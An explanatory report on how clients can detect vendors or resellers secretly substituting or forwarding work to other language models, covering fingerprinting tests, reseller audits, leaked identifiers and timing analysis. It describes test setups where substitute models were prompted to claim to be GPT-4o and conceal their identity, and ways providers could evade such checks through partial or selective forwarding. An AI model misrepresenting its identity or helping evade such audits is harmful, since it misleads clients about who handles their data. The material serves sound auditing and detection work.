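The tester runs the genuine model locally and has it answer each prompt 100 times. The tester then scores every answer, including the suspect's, by how unlikely its wording is under the genuine model. At each point in a text, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. Finally, the tester finds where the suspect's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

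If the suspect is the genuine model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so its positions over 100 prompts should spread evenly from bottom to top. If its answer is instead more surprising than 90 of the reference answers on prompt after prompt, the positions bunch near the top. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how unlikely such bunching would be for the genuine model.

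Zhu and colleagues compared methods by replacing between 0% and 100% of the answers with a substitute's and averaging each test's statistical power over that range. Against heavily compressed 4-bit copies, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. The MMD test, with the same number of requests to the suspect, averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Both tests detected the less compressed 8-bit copies poorly, averaging no more than 0.16 for any of the three models.

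The new rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. Hugging Face's service dropped the space at the start of Mistral's answers, which moved every later character by one position. The MMD test rejected the service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers put the space back. The rank-based test rejected it in 19% of trials without that correction.

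However, the tester needs the model's weights to rank the tokens. This rules out proprietary models such as Claude and GPT, so a client couldn't use the test to check a vendor's claim that its agent runs on one of them.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting compares recalled facts instead of wording, so it needs only ordinary access to the claimed model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses moderately obscure facts, on which a model gives the same answer repeatedly while other models often give a different one. Easy facts can't distinguish models because most models give the same answer, and very obscure facts don't help because a model guesses differently each time. A mistake that a model makes reliably is as useful as a correct answer, and sometimes more distinctive.

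To build a set of test questions, the tester has the claimed model propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. One question for GPT-5.4, for example, asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which the model gives as 126°C. The tester asks the model each question again under different settings and drops any question whose answer changes. The tester can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The 16 models in the main study had between 105 and 681 questions each after filtering.

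Even the genuine model will sometimes contradict its earlier answers, so the next step is to measure how often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 1.3% of its 224 questions, or about three. Because three is a small count, the method assumes a higher rate, the 99% upper confidence limit, which here is about 4.4%. It flags a suspect only if the chance of at least that many mismatches at the assumed rate is less than 5%. For 224 valid answers, the threshold is 16 mismatches, or about 7%.

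The method detected all 155 substitutions the researchers counted, and it rejected none of the 16 controls in which the suspect was the claimed model. Sixteen controls are too few to estimate a low false-positive rate precisely. The researchers later prepared new question sets for 28 models, 13 of them newly released, and the method again rejected no genuine model.

The 155 cases leave out substitutes from a higher price tier than the claimed model, on the grounds that a cheating reseller would have little reason to use them. The test missed 13 of the 85 such pairs, and ten of those misses had GPT-4.1-nano as the claimed model. A small model's stable answers are mostly facts that a larger model also gets right, so the test can mistake the larger model for the smaller one. Hidden delegation may well use a stronger model than the claimed one, since a vendor with a weak model has a motive to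 pass hard jobs to a better one. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests mainly to Opus. The test did detect Claude Opus 4.6 standing in for an older Kimi model, Kimi-K2, so the weakness seems confined to claimed models with short question sets.

### Compressed copies and partial forwarding

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the methods then available against a provider trying to avoid detection. Most failed when the provider substituted a compressed copy of the model. Trained classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. Between an original and its 8-bit copy, their accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. Exam-style benchmarks also barely separated originals from copies. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a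 broad multiple-choice test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Direct questions about a model's size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

The MMD test's power against compressed copies of smaller models stayed below 20%, even when the copy wrote every answer. This is much lower than the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for a similar set of prompts. Their median also covered watermarking and 4-bit compression, which may explain part of the gap. The low power is more consistent with what Zhu and colleagues found for 8-bit copies.

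A client worried about where its data goes can mostly ignore compression, because a vendor that compresses its own model has not sent the data anywhere. Partial forwarding matters much more. The agent in the contract example forwards only long contracts, so any sample of its reports mixes two sources. If a share f of the answers comes from the substitute, the total variation distance from the claimed model is f times what it would be under a complete swap, and the MMD is f² times. At 20% forwarding, only 4% of the MMD is left, and a tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitute equally reliably. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed copy into the output of a large Llama model and found that at 20% the test's power fell to about 5%, the同 rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

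The knowledge-boundary test detects partial forwarding better because its signal is stronger. In simulations using stored answers, Fang and colleagues asked every question twice and could detect partial forwarding 95% of the time once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes comparable to the claimed model had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected at the same rate.

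Those simulations assume that the provider forwards requests at random. A provider that picks out particular users, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, could escape such a test entirely. The manufacturer should therefore test with its own kind of work, including long contracts, sent through its usual account.

Token probabilities would help with some of these problems. Cai and colleagues considered them the strongest software evidence because they reveal small changes in a model's weights that don't show in its text. But many providers don't release them, and the tester again needs a copy of the model for comparison.

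### What audits of resellers found

Unofficial resellers offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They found 17 in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers audited the same eight models on three popular services, a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched 11 of these (46%) to a model other than the one advertised.

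Of the 11 endpoints behind the 46% figure, seven matched another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of these was a reseller's GPT-5-mini that matched the full GPT-5, a substitution that would be unlikely to save the reseller money. Only four endpoints matched a different developer's model.

Two of those four endpoints were sold as GPT-5 but matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. They probably did not run GLM-4-9B, because they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the claimed model on standard tests, and they show that Qwen2.5-7B nearly equals GPT-4o-mini on a science benchmark. But in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 3% on AIME, against 14% for GPT-4o-mini. The two endpoints' answers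 were also much further from LLMmap's stored record of GLM-4-9B than genuine GPT-5's answers were from the record of GPT-5. The endpoints more likely ran a model that was not on the classifier's list, or GPT-5 in an unusual configuration.

Other cases look stronger because separate evidence agrees. One reseller's DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons at length before answering, matched the ordinary DeepSeek-Chat. The reseller's version also scored 39 points below the official one on AIME, as one would expect if it had skipped that reasoning.

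The number of false alarms among the 11 depends on LLMmap's error rate, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. On a small testbed of six endpoints whose models were known, Zhang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 5%. (The MMD test had rates of about 5% and 19%.) When Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 genuine models, it misidentified five. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, LLMmap would have produced about one false alarm at the 3% rate and seven or eight at the rate Fang and colleagues found.

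Fang and colleagues also audited resellers with their own method and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven platforms. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models they checked. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The method flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. One would expect this pattern from resellers cutting costs, but nobody outside the platforms knows which models were running.

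Neither audit gives a base rate for vendor agents. Both covered a market where false claims seemed likely from the start, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend their findings on model identity even to the other 14 services on their list.

### Innocent reasons for a positive result

A vendor can run exactly the model it claims and still fail a comparison. The most common cause may be a system prompt that the client can't see. Wang and colleagues took five open models and changed only the system prompt, using a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. With just the single space, the MMD test rejected three of the five models. Real services often make such changes. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 44% departed from the model's official prompt template in some way.

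Fang and colleagues ran a similar trial on five commercial models, varying the role prompt, the randomness setting and whether the prompt included retrieved documents. Every flag in both trials was a false alarm.

| Test | False alarms when only the system prompt changed | False alarms when prompts and settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test on matching characters | 10 of 15 | 29 of 30 |
| Rank-based test | 8 of 15 | Not tested |
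| LLMmap | 3 of 15, in an adapted version | 19 of 30 |
| Test of tool choices | 1 of 15 | Not tested |
| Knowledge-boundary test | Not tested | 0 of 30 |

These comparisons call for some caution because each team was testing its own method against rivals (the tool-choice test in one case, the knowledge-boundary test in the other). The second trial also violated the MMD test's assumption that both sources use the same settings. But a client can't ensure that the settings match either, because it doesn't know the vendor's settings.

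Prompts can also affect the knowledge-boundary test. In a separate set of 15 harder trials, the test wrongly rejected two genuine models, one of them after a system prompt allowed approximate answers. A vendor could have good reasons for such an instruction.

Hardware and batching have smaller effects. Servers usually process several customers' requests together, and different chips and programs round numbers differently, so the same model can produce slightly different probabilities between runs. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most likely token every time, which in theory makes the output repeatable. Across 100 prompts, the outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines, so checking for identical text doesn't work. Tests that compare distributions are less affected. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds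 of graphics processor, the rank-based test flagged them as different in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance, and the MMD test did so in 8% to 14%.

Tests differ in whether they flag compressed models. Fang and colleagues checked nine services that ran compressed versions of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and flagged none.

Silent updates can make an old reference sample misleading. Fang and colleagues retested 16 models through the same providers for six months. All were stable for seven weeks, but by September GLM-5 disagreed with its own March answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A client still using the March answers would have accused an honest vendor of switching models. Sampling the vendor and the developer on the same day largely avoids this, as long as both update at the same time.

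Vendors can also change how much a model reasons before it answers. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint, yet they scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official version scored 84%. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may have limited the model's reasoning to save money. If so, customers would have a legitimate complaint, but the low scores would not show that another model wrote the answers.

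### From models to agents

All of these tests treat the service as a single model that returns its own words. In the contract example, the vendor's agent rewrites the second company's findings before the manufacturer sees them, so the report's wording comes largely from the vendor's model, even where the judgement came from elsewhere. A comparison of wording would mostly identify the last model to edit the text. Substance, such as which clauses a model tends to overlook, might survive rewriting better. None of the trials described above put a rewriting step between the model and the tester, so how much survives is an open question.

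The manufacturer also has no independent reference sample for a private agent. It could use the agent's past work instead, since Gao and colleagues designed their test partly to detect changes in a service over time. For example, it might send the agent the same 25 contracts several times each quarter and compare the reports. This could reveal a change in June, but it would miss delegation that began on the first day, and a new system prompt would look much the same as a new supplier.

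A tester can also put knowledge-boundary questions directly to the agent, as Fang and colleagues did with three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex) in four configurations. Every agent's answers agreed with those of the model it was supposed to be using, which shows that an agent's long system prompt needn't cause false alarms. None of the trials involved a substitute model, so they don't show that the test would catch a swap. A different kind of agent, such as one that reviews contracts, might refuse to discuss boiling points. If it can search the web, it might look up the correct figure where the bare model would have repeated its usual mistake.

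Wang and colleagues designed their test for agents. It presents a model with several tools that do the same job, such as three for creating a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such choices, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small models and never judged a model to be different from itself. The preference seems to come from training more than from the prompt, which is why hidden system prompts rarely change the result. A provider could avoid detection by serving the genuine model for about half of requests, or 40% with one of the two pairs of models tried. The client must also be able to offer the tools and see which one the model picks. A software developer who builds on a model usually can, but a manufacturer that receives finished reports can't.

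Research on text by several authors has mostly tried to separate human writing from machine writing. In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score each piece of a document for signs of machine writing and look for points where the scores shift. The same approach could in principle detect a shift from one model to another, but the signal would probably be weaker. *LA-CPD* (2026), which also divides documents between human and AI authors, warns that its results should not be the sole basis for decisions about legal liability.

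*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) comes closer to the client's problem. It describes a way to work out which agent in a group wrote each segment of a finished text, using a secret statistical signal that somebody has to build into each agent's word choices in advance. An honest vendor could offer this to its clients, but one that hides a supplier won't mark the supplier's text.

Without such signals, a client can judge only by style, and the styles of the leading models are converging. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), five frontier models tried to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 laboratories, with no list of candidates. The three strongest attributed almost every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. A client who applied this method to Moonshot's service would have concluded that Claude was writing the answers, whether or not Moonshot was forwarding requests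 to it.

Even correctly identifying a second model may not reveal a breach of contract. An agent may lawfully use one model to read documents, another to draft and a third to check the draft, and the contract may let the vendor change these models at will. Signs of two models in one report are a problem only if the vendor promised to use a single model.

A detected substitution also doesn't show that work left the vendor, which may be running the substitute on its own machines. A clean result doesn't prove that the work stayed there. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five hosting routes, and their method accepted all five. That is the right result for a check of the model's identity, but it means the manufacturer's contracts could have gone through any of the five routes without changing the outcome of the test.

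## Can errors and leaked identifiers reveal a hidden service?

Errors may show a client details that the vendor would usually leave out of a finished report, such as a malformed request to a tool, an error message from another company's server or an internal model name. Clients can't count on such accidents, but some are stronger evidence of a hidden service than any comparison of wording.

### How a broken tool call can identify a model

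An agent uses a tool by writing a request in a strict format, usually JSON, which has fixed rules for quotation marks, brackets and special characters. If one character is out of place, the program that reads the request, called a parser, returns an error, and the agent normally tries again. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses these failures and retries to work out which model is behind an agent.

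The tester asks the agent to call a tool and copy an awkward string (the probe) exactly into one of the tool's fields. One probe is "ID-892" with an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, after the hyphen. OpenAI's GPT-4o usually copies it correctly. Meta's Llama-3 models often add a raw line break after the invisible character. JSON doesn't allow raw line breaks inside a string, so the parser rejects the request.

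Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures largely to tokenizers. When a tokenizer splits an unusual string into odd fragments, the model is more likely to repeat it incorrectly. In their data, the more differently two models' tokenizers split a probe, the more the models' failure rates on it tended to differ. The rank correlation was moderate (0.54), so other differences between the models probably matter too.

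The first error can't distinguish models that share a tokenizer, such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3. Both make the same mistake on the example above, but they tend to fix it differently. The smaller model often cuts the string short, which causes a second error because the value is no longer valid. It can repeat this until it runs out of attempts. The larger model more often writes the line break in the escaped form that JSON accepts.

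A computer search finds the probes by repeatedly altering strings and keeping the best. It favours strings that the claimed model rarely breaks but the substitutes often break, that produce varied failure rates across the candidates, and that the tokenizers split differently. The researchers collected 100 probes this way, used 50 to measure each model's usual behaviour, and kept the other 50 for the test.

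### Scoring the repairs

The method describes each model's repairs as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. For a candidate model M, the probability of a trace (the first outcome and the repairs that follow) is:

P(trace | M) = P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × P(r₃ | r₂, E, M) × …

Here E is the outcome of the first call, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the repairs in order. The tester multiplies the probability of E by the probability of r₁ given E, and then by the probability of each later repair given the previous one. The tester estimates these probabilities from the first 50 probes, adding one to every count so that a repair that never came up doesn't get a probability of zero.

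The score for each candidate combines all the traces:

Score(M) = sum over all probes of [log P(trace | M) ÷ max(1, L − 1)]

L is the number of calls in the trace, so L − 1 is the number of repairs. Dividing by L − 1 stops a few long retry loops from outweighing everything else. The tester names the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose two invented models share a tokenizer and break a certain string equally often, with the same error.

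| Event | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| The first call causes the error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The first repair is to cut the string short | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The first repair is to escape the character | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| After cutting, the next repair is to escape | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After escaping, the next repair is to cut | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose an agent breaks the string, cuts it short, fails again and then escapes the character. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.112 for the small model and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192 for the large one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of the large model. With two repairs, the large model also scores higher, at ln(0.192) ÷ 2 = −0.83 against ln(0.112) ÷ 2 = −1.09 for the small one.

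If the agent had escaped first and cut second, the probabilities would be 0.120 and 0.056, with the small model's being higher. Both sequences contain one cut and one escape, so a method that only counted repairs could not tell them apart.

After the division by L − 1, the gap between two scores is no longer the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a client can't read the strength of the evidence directly from it.

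### What the AgentTrace trials found

In the trials, the claimed model was GPT-4o, and the five substitutes were open-weight models: Llama-3 8B and 70B, Mistral-7B, and Qwen-2.5 7B and 72B. Each substitute had a system prompt with instructions to say it was GPT-4o and conceal its real identity. Each of the six models went through 100 trials with the 50 held-out probes.

| What the method used | Correct identifications |
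|---|---|
| Stylometry, meaning the frequencies of words and phrases | 29.6% |
| Cross-perplexity, meaning which candidate finds the text least surprising | 52.6% |
| The first outcome only | 66.8% |
| Counts of repairs, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
| The first outcome and the repairs in order (AgentTrace) | 96.0% |

Guessing at random among six models would be right about 17% of the time. The 66.8% accuracy from the first outcome alone is almost exactly what a tester would get by always recognising the model's family and guessing at random within the Llama and Qwen pairs. Adding the full sequence of repairs raised accuracy within those pairs from 50% to 93% for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Full AgentTrace needed few probes, reaching 65.2% accuracy with one and 92.8% with ten.

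AgentTrace did better than 96% at telling whether the agent runs GPT-4o at all, which is what a client would mostly want to know. It recognised the genuine model in 98 of 100 trials. Its F1 score for GPT-4o, which combines that figure with the share of "GPT-4o" verdicts that were right, implies that it mistook a substitute for GPT-4o at most once in 500 trials. Nearly all the other errors confused one substitute with another. Stylometry recognised the genuine model 94% of the time, but its F1 score implies that it also accepted about 40% of the substitutes as GPT-4o.

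These rates are less general than the number of trials suggests. Every trial used the whole test set of 50 probes, so the repetitions show how much a model's behaviour varies from run to run, but not how well the method would do with new probes.

All six models date from 2024. Newer ones may copy the same strings without error, leaving no repairs to analyse. The method also always names one of the six, even if the agent runs something else. A strong substitute that made few errors on the probes could pass for GPT-4o, because the search chose strings that GPT-4o handles well. Zhao and colleagues call for tests on unseen model versions.

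For most clients, the harder requirement is being able to see the arguments that the agent sends to its tools and the errors that the parser returns. In the trials, only the model changed, while the tools, parser and retry rules stayed the same. A software developer who runs an agent on a rented model and suspects the provider of secretly using another model is in a similar position. The manufacturer in the contract example receives only finished reports, so it can't see the arguments or errors.

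The manufacturer could get closer to detecting a hidden service if the vendor's agent had to use a tool that the manufacturer runs, such as a document store. The manufacturer could then log every argument the agent sends and write the error messages it receives. But this evidence would identify the model that called the tool, which might be the vendor's own even if another company's model read the contracts.

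Ordinary software can also erase the signal. Some systems rebuild every tool request in clean JSON or strip invisible characters before parsing, and an honest vendor might do this to make its agent more reliable. If a system ends the session after one failure, the tester gets only the first outcome, which can at best identify the family.

### Which leaked names to trust

Sometimes a service's name appears in the traffic or on the screen, so a client doesn't need to infer one. The name's value as evidence depends on what wrote it.

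| Leak, strongest first | What wrote it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier in a request or in a reply's model field | The vendor's or provider's software | Which model the software asked for or reported using | The label may be an alias or out of date |
| Live error from a provider | The provider's server, sometimes with changes by the vendor's software | Which company's service handled a request | The request may have been for a side task |
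| Phrase in generated text | A language model | Very little by itself | The model may have learned the phrase in training |

Where a name appears matters more than its form. In July, Kimi K3 called itself claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which has the exact form of a machine identifier, but the model generated that string as part of an answer. The same string in a reply's model field would have been far stronger evidence of a hidden service.

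### The identifier in Cursor's traffic

Cursor, an AI code editor, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post credited the model's gains to extra training but didn't name the model Cursor had started from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Within hours, a developer called Fynn posted an identifier from Cursor's traffic: accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast.

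Anysphere makes Cursor. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), "kimi-k2p5" refers to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and "rl" to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The numbers look like a date (17 March) and a training step.

News reports disagree about where the identifier appeared. Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash After Revealing Its Coding Model Was Built On Moonshot* says it appeared in the system's responses, while VentureBeat says Fynn intercepted an outgoing request. Fynn's post, reproduced in KOCPC's *Embarrassing! Cursor’s self-developed programming model Composer 2 was caught* (2026), supports VentureBeat's account. Fynn had been "messing with the OpenAI base URL in Cursor", a setting that changes where Cursor sends model requests.

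According to LiteLLM's *Cursor Integration*, a guide to routing Cursor's traffic through other software, with that setting Cursor's own servers prepare the request and send it to the address the user has entered. Fynn was therefore receiving a request meant for the company that hosts the model, and it contained the identifier of the model to run. A client normally can't see the connection between Cursor's servers and that company, but the setting had redirected it to Fynn.

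Cursor soon confirmed the finding. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, had said that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's, in posts that later disappeared from public view. A matching tokenizer is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a developer can reuse a published tokenizer in a model it trains from scratch.

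Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which was right about the base but left out a stage of training. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Cursor says only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the original Kimi. After that much retraining, a statistical comparison of Composer 2's answers with those of ordinary Kimi K2.5 might well have indicated two different models, even though the identifier showed that one was built from the other.

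It did not show that Moonshot received anyone's code. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so others can run it without Moonshot's involvement. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Fireworks AI also says it ran the model during Composer 2's reinforcement learning and reused production capacity for that work.

Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese edition of its security page, lists Fireworks, Baseten and Together as hosts of Cursor's own models and says that all three see code data. Cursor says it uses no Chinese company directly as a data processor and that, as far as it knows, neither do its processors. The hosts have agreed to store no data from customers who have Privacy Mode on. If data sharing is on, they may temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance. These are Cursor's own statements, and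 the identifier can't confirm or refute them. But a customer who saw "kimi" and worried about Moonshot would have been worried about the wrong company, because the hosts handled the code.

The identifier also couldn't show whether Cursor had permission. Du publicly asked why Cursor hadn't respected Moonshot's licence, which requires very large commercial products to display the Kimi K2.5 name. The next day, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. The companies haven't published its terms.

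Later clients couldn't repeat Fynn's test because Cursor soon blocked this kind of interception in Composer 2, as it had in Composer 1.5. According to LiteLLM, Cursor now refuses to run its own models when a user supplies a custom key. But the company has become more open about the models' origin. Its product page, *Composer*, states that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5.

Even a genuine identifier may not name the model that answers, because people choose these labels and can change them. LiteLLM describes one set-up in which a separate setting decides which model runs, whatever name the user picks in Cursor, so a user who chose "litellm-claude" could get replies from a different model. Fynn's identifier was more convincing because it contained details that Cursor had no obvious reason to invent, and because Cursor and Moonshot both then confirmed it.

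### Error messages from another company

An error message can reveal which provider is running a model, which the model's name alone can't. In a thread on Cursor's support forum, *Kimi/kimi-k2.5 cannot be called to execute tool calls in cursor*, a user reported that Kimi K2.5 failed whenever it tried to use a tool. A reply traced the error to DashScope, Alibaba's model service, which rejected the requests because Cursor had left out a required field.

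The user had set up that provider, so nothing was hidden. If a vendor had done the same in secret, the error would have been valuable evidence about where the data went. Moonshot made the model, but Alibaba's server returned the error, so that server must have received the request. A live error like this can be better evidence of who holds the client's text than a model identifier.

The style of an error is much weaker evidence than a company's name. In another forum thread, *Requests are sent to incorrect endpoint when using base URL override*, users got an error about a missing "messages" field because Cursor had sent a request in one of OpenAI's formats to an address that expected a different one. Many companies accept OpenAI's formats, so a client who received this error couldn't conclude that OpenAI had sent it.

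Software between the provider and the client may also rewrite the message. LiteLLM reports that Cursor shows "User API Key Rate limit exceeded" when a server limits requests, but also when the server fails or never replies. If the address doesn't exist on the public internet, Cursor first tells the user that the model provider is limiting requests, although no provider has received a request. A client should try to get the original error, with its status code and request number, before relying on the displayed message.

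A genuine error can still come from work the client would consider minor. According to its security page, Cursor may use OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for background tasks and summaries, regardless of which provider the user has selected. So an OpenAI error during a Claude session could be genuine even if OpenAI's model wrote none of the code. The name "Opus" in a Claude Fable session also doesn't have to mean that the vendor is hiding anything, because Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* discloses that Cursor automatically makes the safety switch between the two models.

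### Grok and OpenAI's policy

In December 2023, a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to modify some malware. Grok refused, citing "OpenAI's use case policy", the Daily Dot reported. The refusal looked like a leak from a hidden service, and some users suspected that xAI had built Grok with OpenAI's code.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI researcher who worked on Grok, gave a different explanation, quoted in The Hindu. He said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally included some when it trained Grok on web text. This account is plausible, though xAI had an obvious interest in it. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and people had posted many of its refusals online with OpenAI's name in them.

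The wording of Grok's refusal alone couldn't rule out that the request had been forwarded to ChatGPT. But the reply was ordinary generated text, with no status code, request number or model field from OpenAI's servers. A model can imitate an error message as easily as a refusal, so a screenshot of a chat is a poor substitute for the underlying reply.

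## Can response times or the bill reveal a hidden service?

Leaked names and error messages turn up by accident, but the manufacturer in the contract example can time every reply and record the price of most without the vendor's help. Forwarding a contract should affect both time and price, since the text travels further and someone has to pay the second company. However, the added delay is usually small compared with the normal variation in response times, and the vendor decides what appears on the bill.

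### Where the time goes

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and produces the first token. During decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one by one. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in model servers, describes two measurements that a client can make if the service streams its text. The time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and it consists mostly of queueing and prefill. The inter-token latency is the gap between one token and the next. For an answer of N tokens:

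total time = time to first token + the sum of the N − 1 gaps that follow

If the first token takes 0.6 seconds and each later token takes 17 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 0.6 + 499 × 0.017, or about 9.1 seconds.

An agent may call a model several times and use tools in between, so the wait for a contract report has more parts.

| Part of the wait | What lengthens it | What hidden delegation may change |
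|---|---|---|
| Network travel between client and vendor | Distance and congestion | Nothing |
| Queueing | Busy servers | The contract may wait in a second queue |
| Reading the input | Long contracts | A second model may have to read the contract again |
| Generating tokens | Long answers, hidden reasoning, slow models | Another model's speed replaces the vendor's own or adds to it |
| Tool calls | Slow searches and databases | The delegate's working time may look like a slow tool |
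| Extra hop to another company | Distance between the two companies | Adds travel time, often only tens of milliseconds |

The client sees only the total response time, plus the time to first token if the service streams. Forwarding to another company always adds a network hop, but that is among the smallest parts of the total. The larger parts can get longer or shorter. A vendor that stops using its own slow model and forwards contracts to a faster one will reply sooner. Zhu and colleagues list cost and pressure to shorten the time to first token among providers' reasons for serving smaller models than they advertise. A client should therefore look for faster replies as well as slower ones.

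Human delegates are easier to notice, especially if the delays are longer at night and on weekends.

### How many requests it takes to detect an extra hop

Suppose forwarding adds 80 milliseconds to each reply, and response times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The client compares two groups of requests, one that it knows the vendor handled alone and one that it suspects the vendor forwarded. The standard formula for the number of requests in each group is:

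n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the added delay. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 90% power, z₂ is 1.28. The first squared bracket is about 10.5 and the second is 625, so each group needs about 13,000 requests. A manufacturer that sends 50 contracts every working day would take about a year to fill one group.

As with comparisons of text, partial forwarding makes detection much harder. If the vendor forwards only one contract in five, the average delay falls to 16 milliseconds and each group needs about 330,000 requests.

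The client can reduce the number of requests needed by reducing the variation in response times. Sending the same short request repeatedly might bring the standard deviation down to 0.2 seconds, and about 130 requests per group would then be enough. But the vendor in the example forwards only long contracts, so this test would miss the forwarding.

A trustworthy baseline is harder to get than a large sample. Comparing this year's response times with last year's would miss forwarding that began on the first day of service, and it could flag an 80-millisecond change caused by new servers or heavier customer use.

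### Speed and rhythm

Differences in generation speed can be larger than the delay from an extra hop, but competing models often run at similar speeds. Around 19 July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3 at about 62 tokens a second and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 57, according to the blog post *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026). Given Anthropic's account of forwarding to Opus, a suspicious Kimi customer would have had to make a similar comparison.

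At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes 8.1 seconds from K3 and 8.8 seconds from Opus 4.8 once it has started. One reply is not enough to tell them apart. With the same 2-second standard deviation, about 170 answers of equal length per group could reveal the 0.7-second difference, but only if both services ran at a steady speed, and a model's speed depends on its hardware and how busy the host is.

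A user's impression of speed is even less reliable. The blogger found K3 "very slow" at first, although Artificial Analysis had measured it as faster than Opus 4.8 and quicker to start responding. The post's possible explanations include hidden reasoning before the visible text, an unfamiliar cadence, and OpenRouter, the routing service through which the blogger used the model.

Average speed also leaves out most of the timing detail in a streamed reply. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps between individual tokens to test whether their pattern identifies a model. They began with 16 small open models on a single graphics processor. Each had its own typical gap, and larger models in the same family were generally slower. The same models ran roughly ten times slower on an ordinary processor, so the pattern depends on the hardware as well as the model.

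The researchers then moved the client further away. Over a network, they had to measure the gaps between packets (the units in which data travels), and one packet can hold several tokens.

| Where the client was | Average gap, across the 16 models | Standard deviation of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| On the same machine | 2.9 to 9.9 milliseconds | 0.2 to 1.1 milliseconds |
| On the same local network | 3.2 to 10.3 milliseconds | 5.0 to 9.4 milliseconds |
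| In Sweden, with the server in Qatar | 57 to 176 milliseconds | 101 to 306 milliseconds |

Over the internet, each model's gaps varied so much that the models' distributions largely overlapped. A neural network trained on the raw gaps and packet sizes memorised its training data and did poorly on new data. The researchers got better results by first computing 36 features, such as burst rate and regularity, over half-second windows. The classifier then reached F1 scores above 0.85 for most of the small models, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 for models in Microsoft's Phi family.

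The researchers also tested ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The weighted F1 score was 85% when the training and test traffic came from different days. It fell to 74% when the training traffic came from Qatar and the test traffic from Sweden, and to 71% through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an extra server. Most errors were mix-ups between models from the same company.

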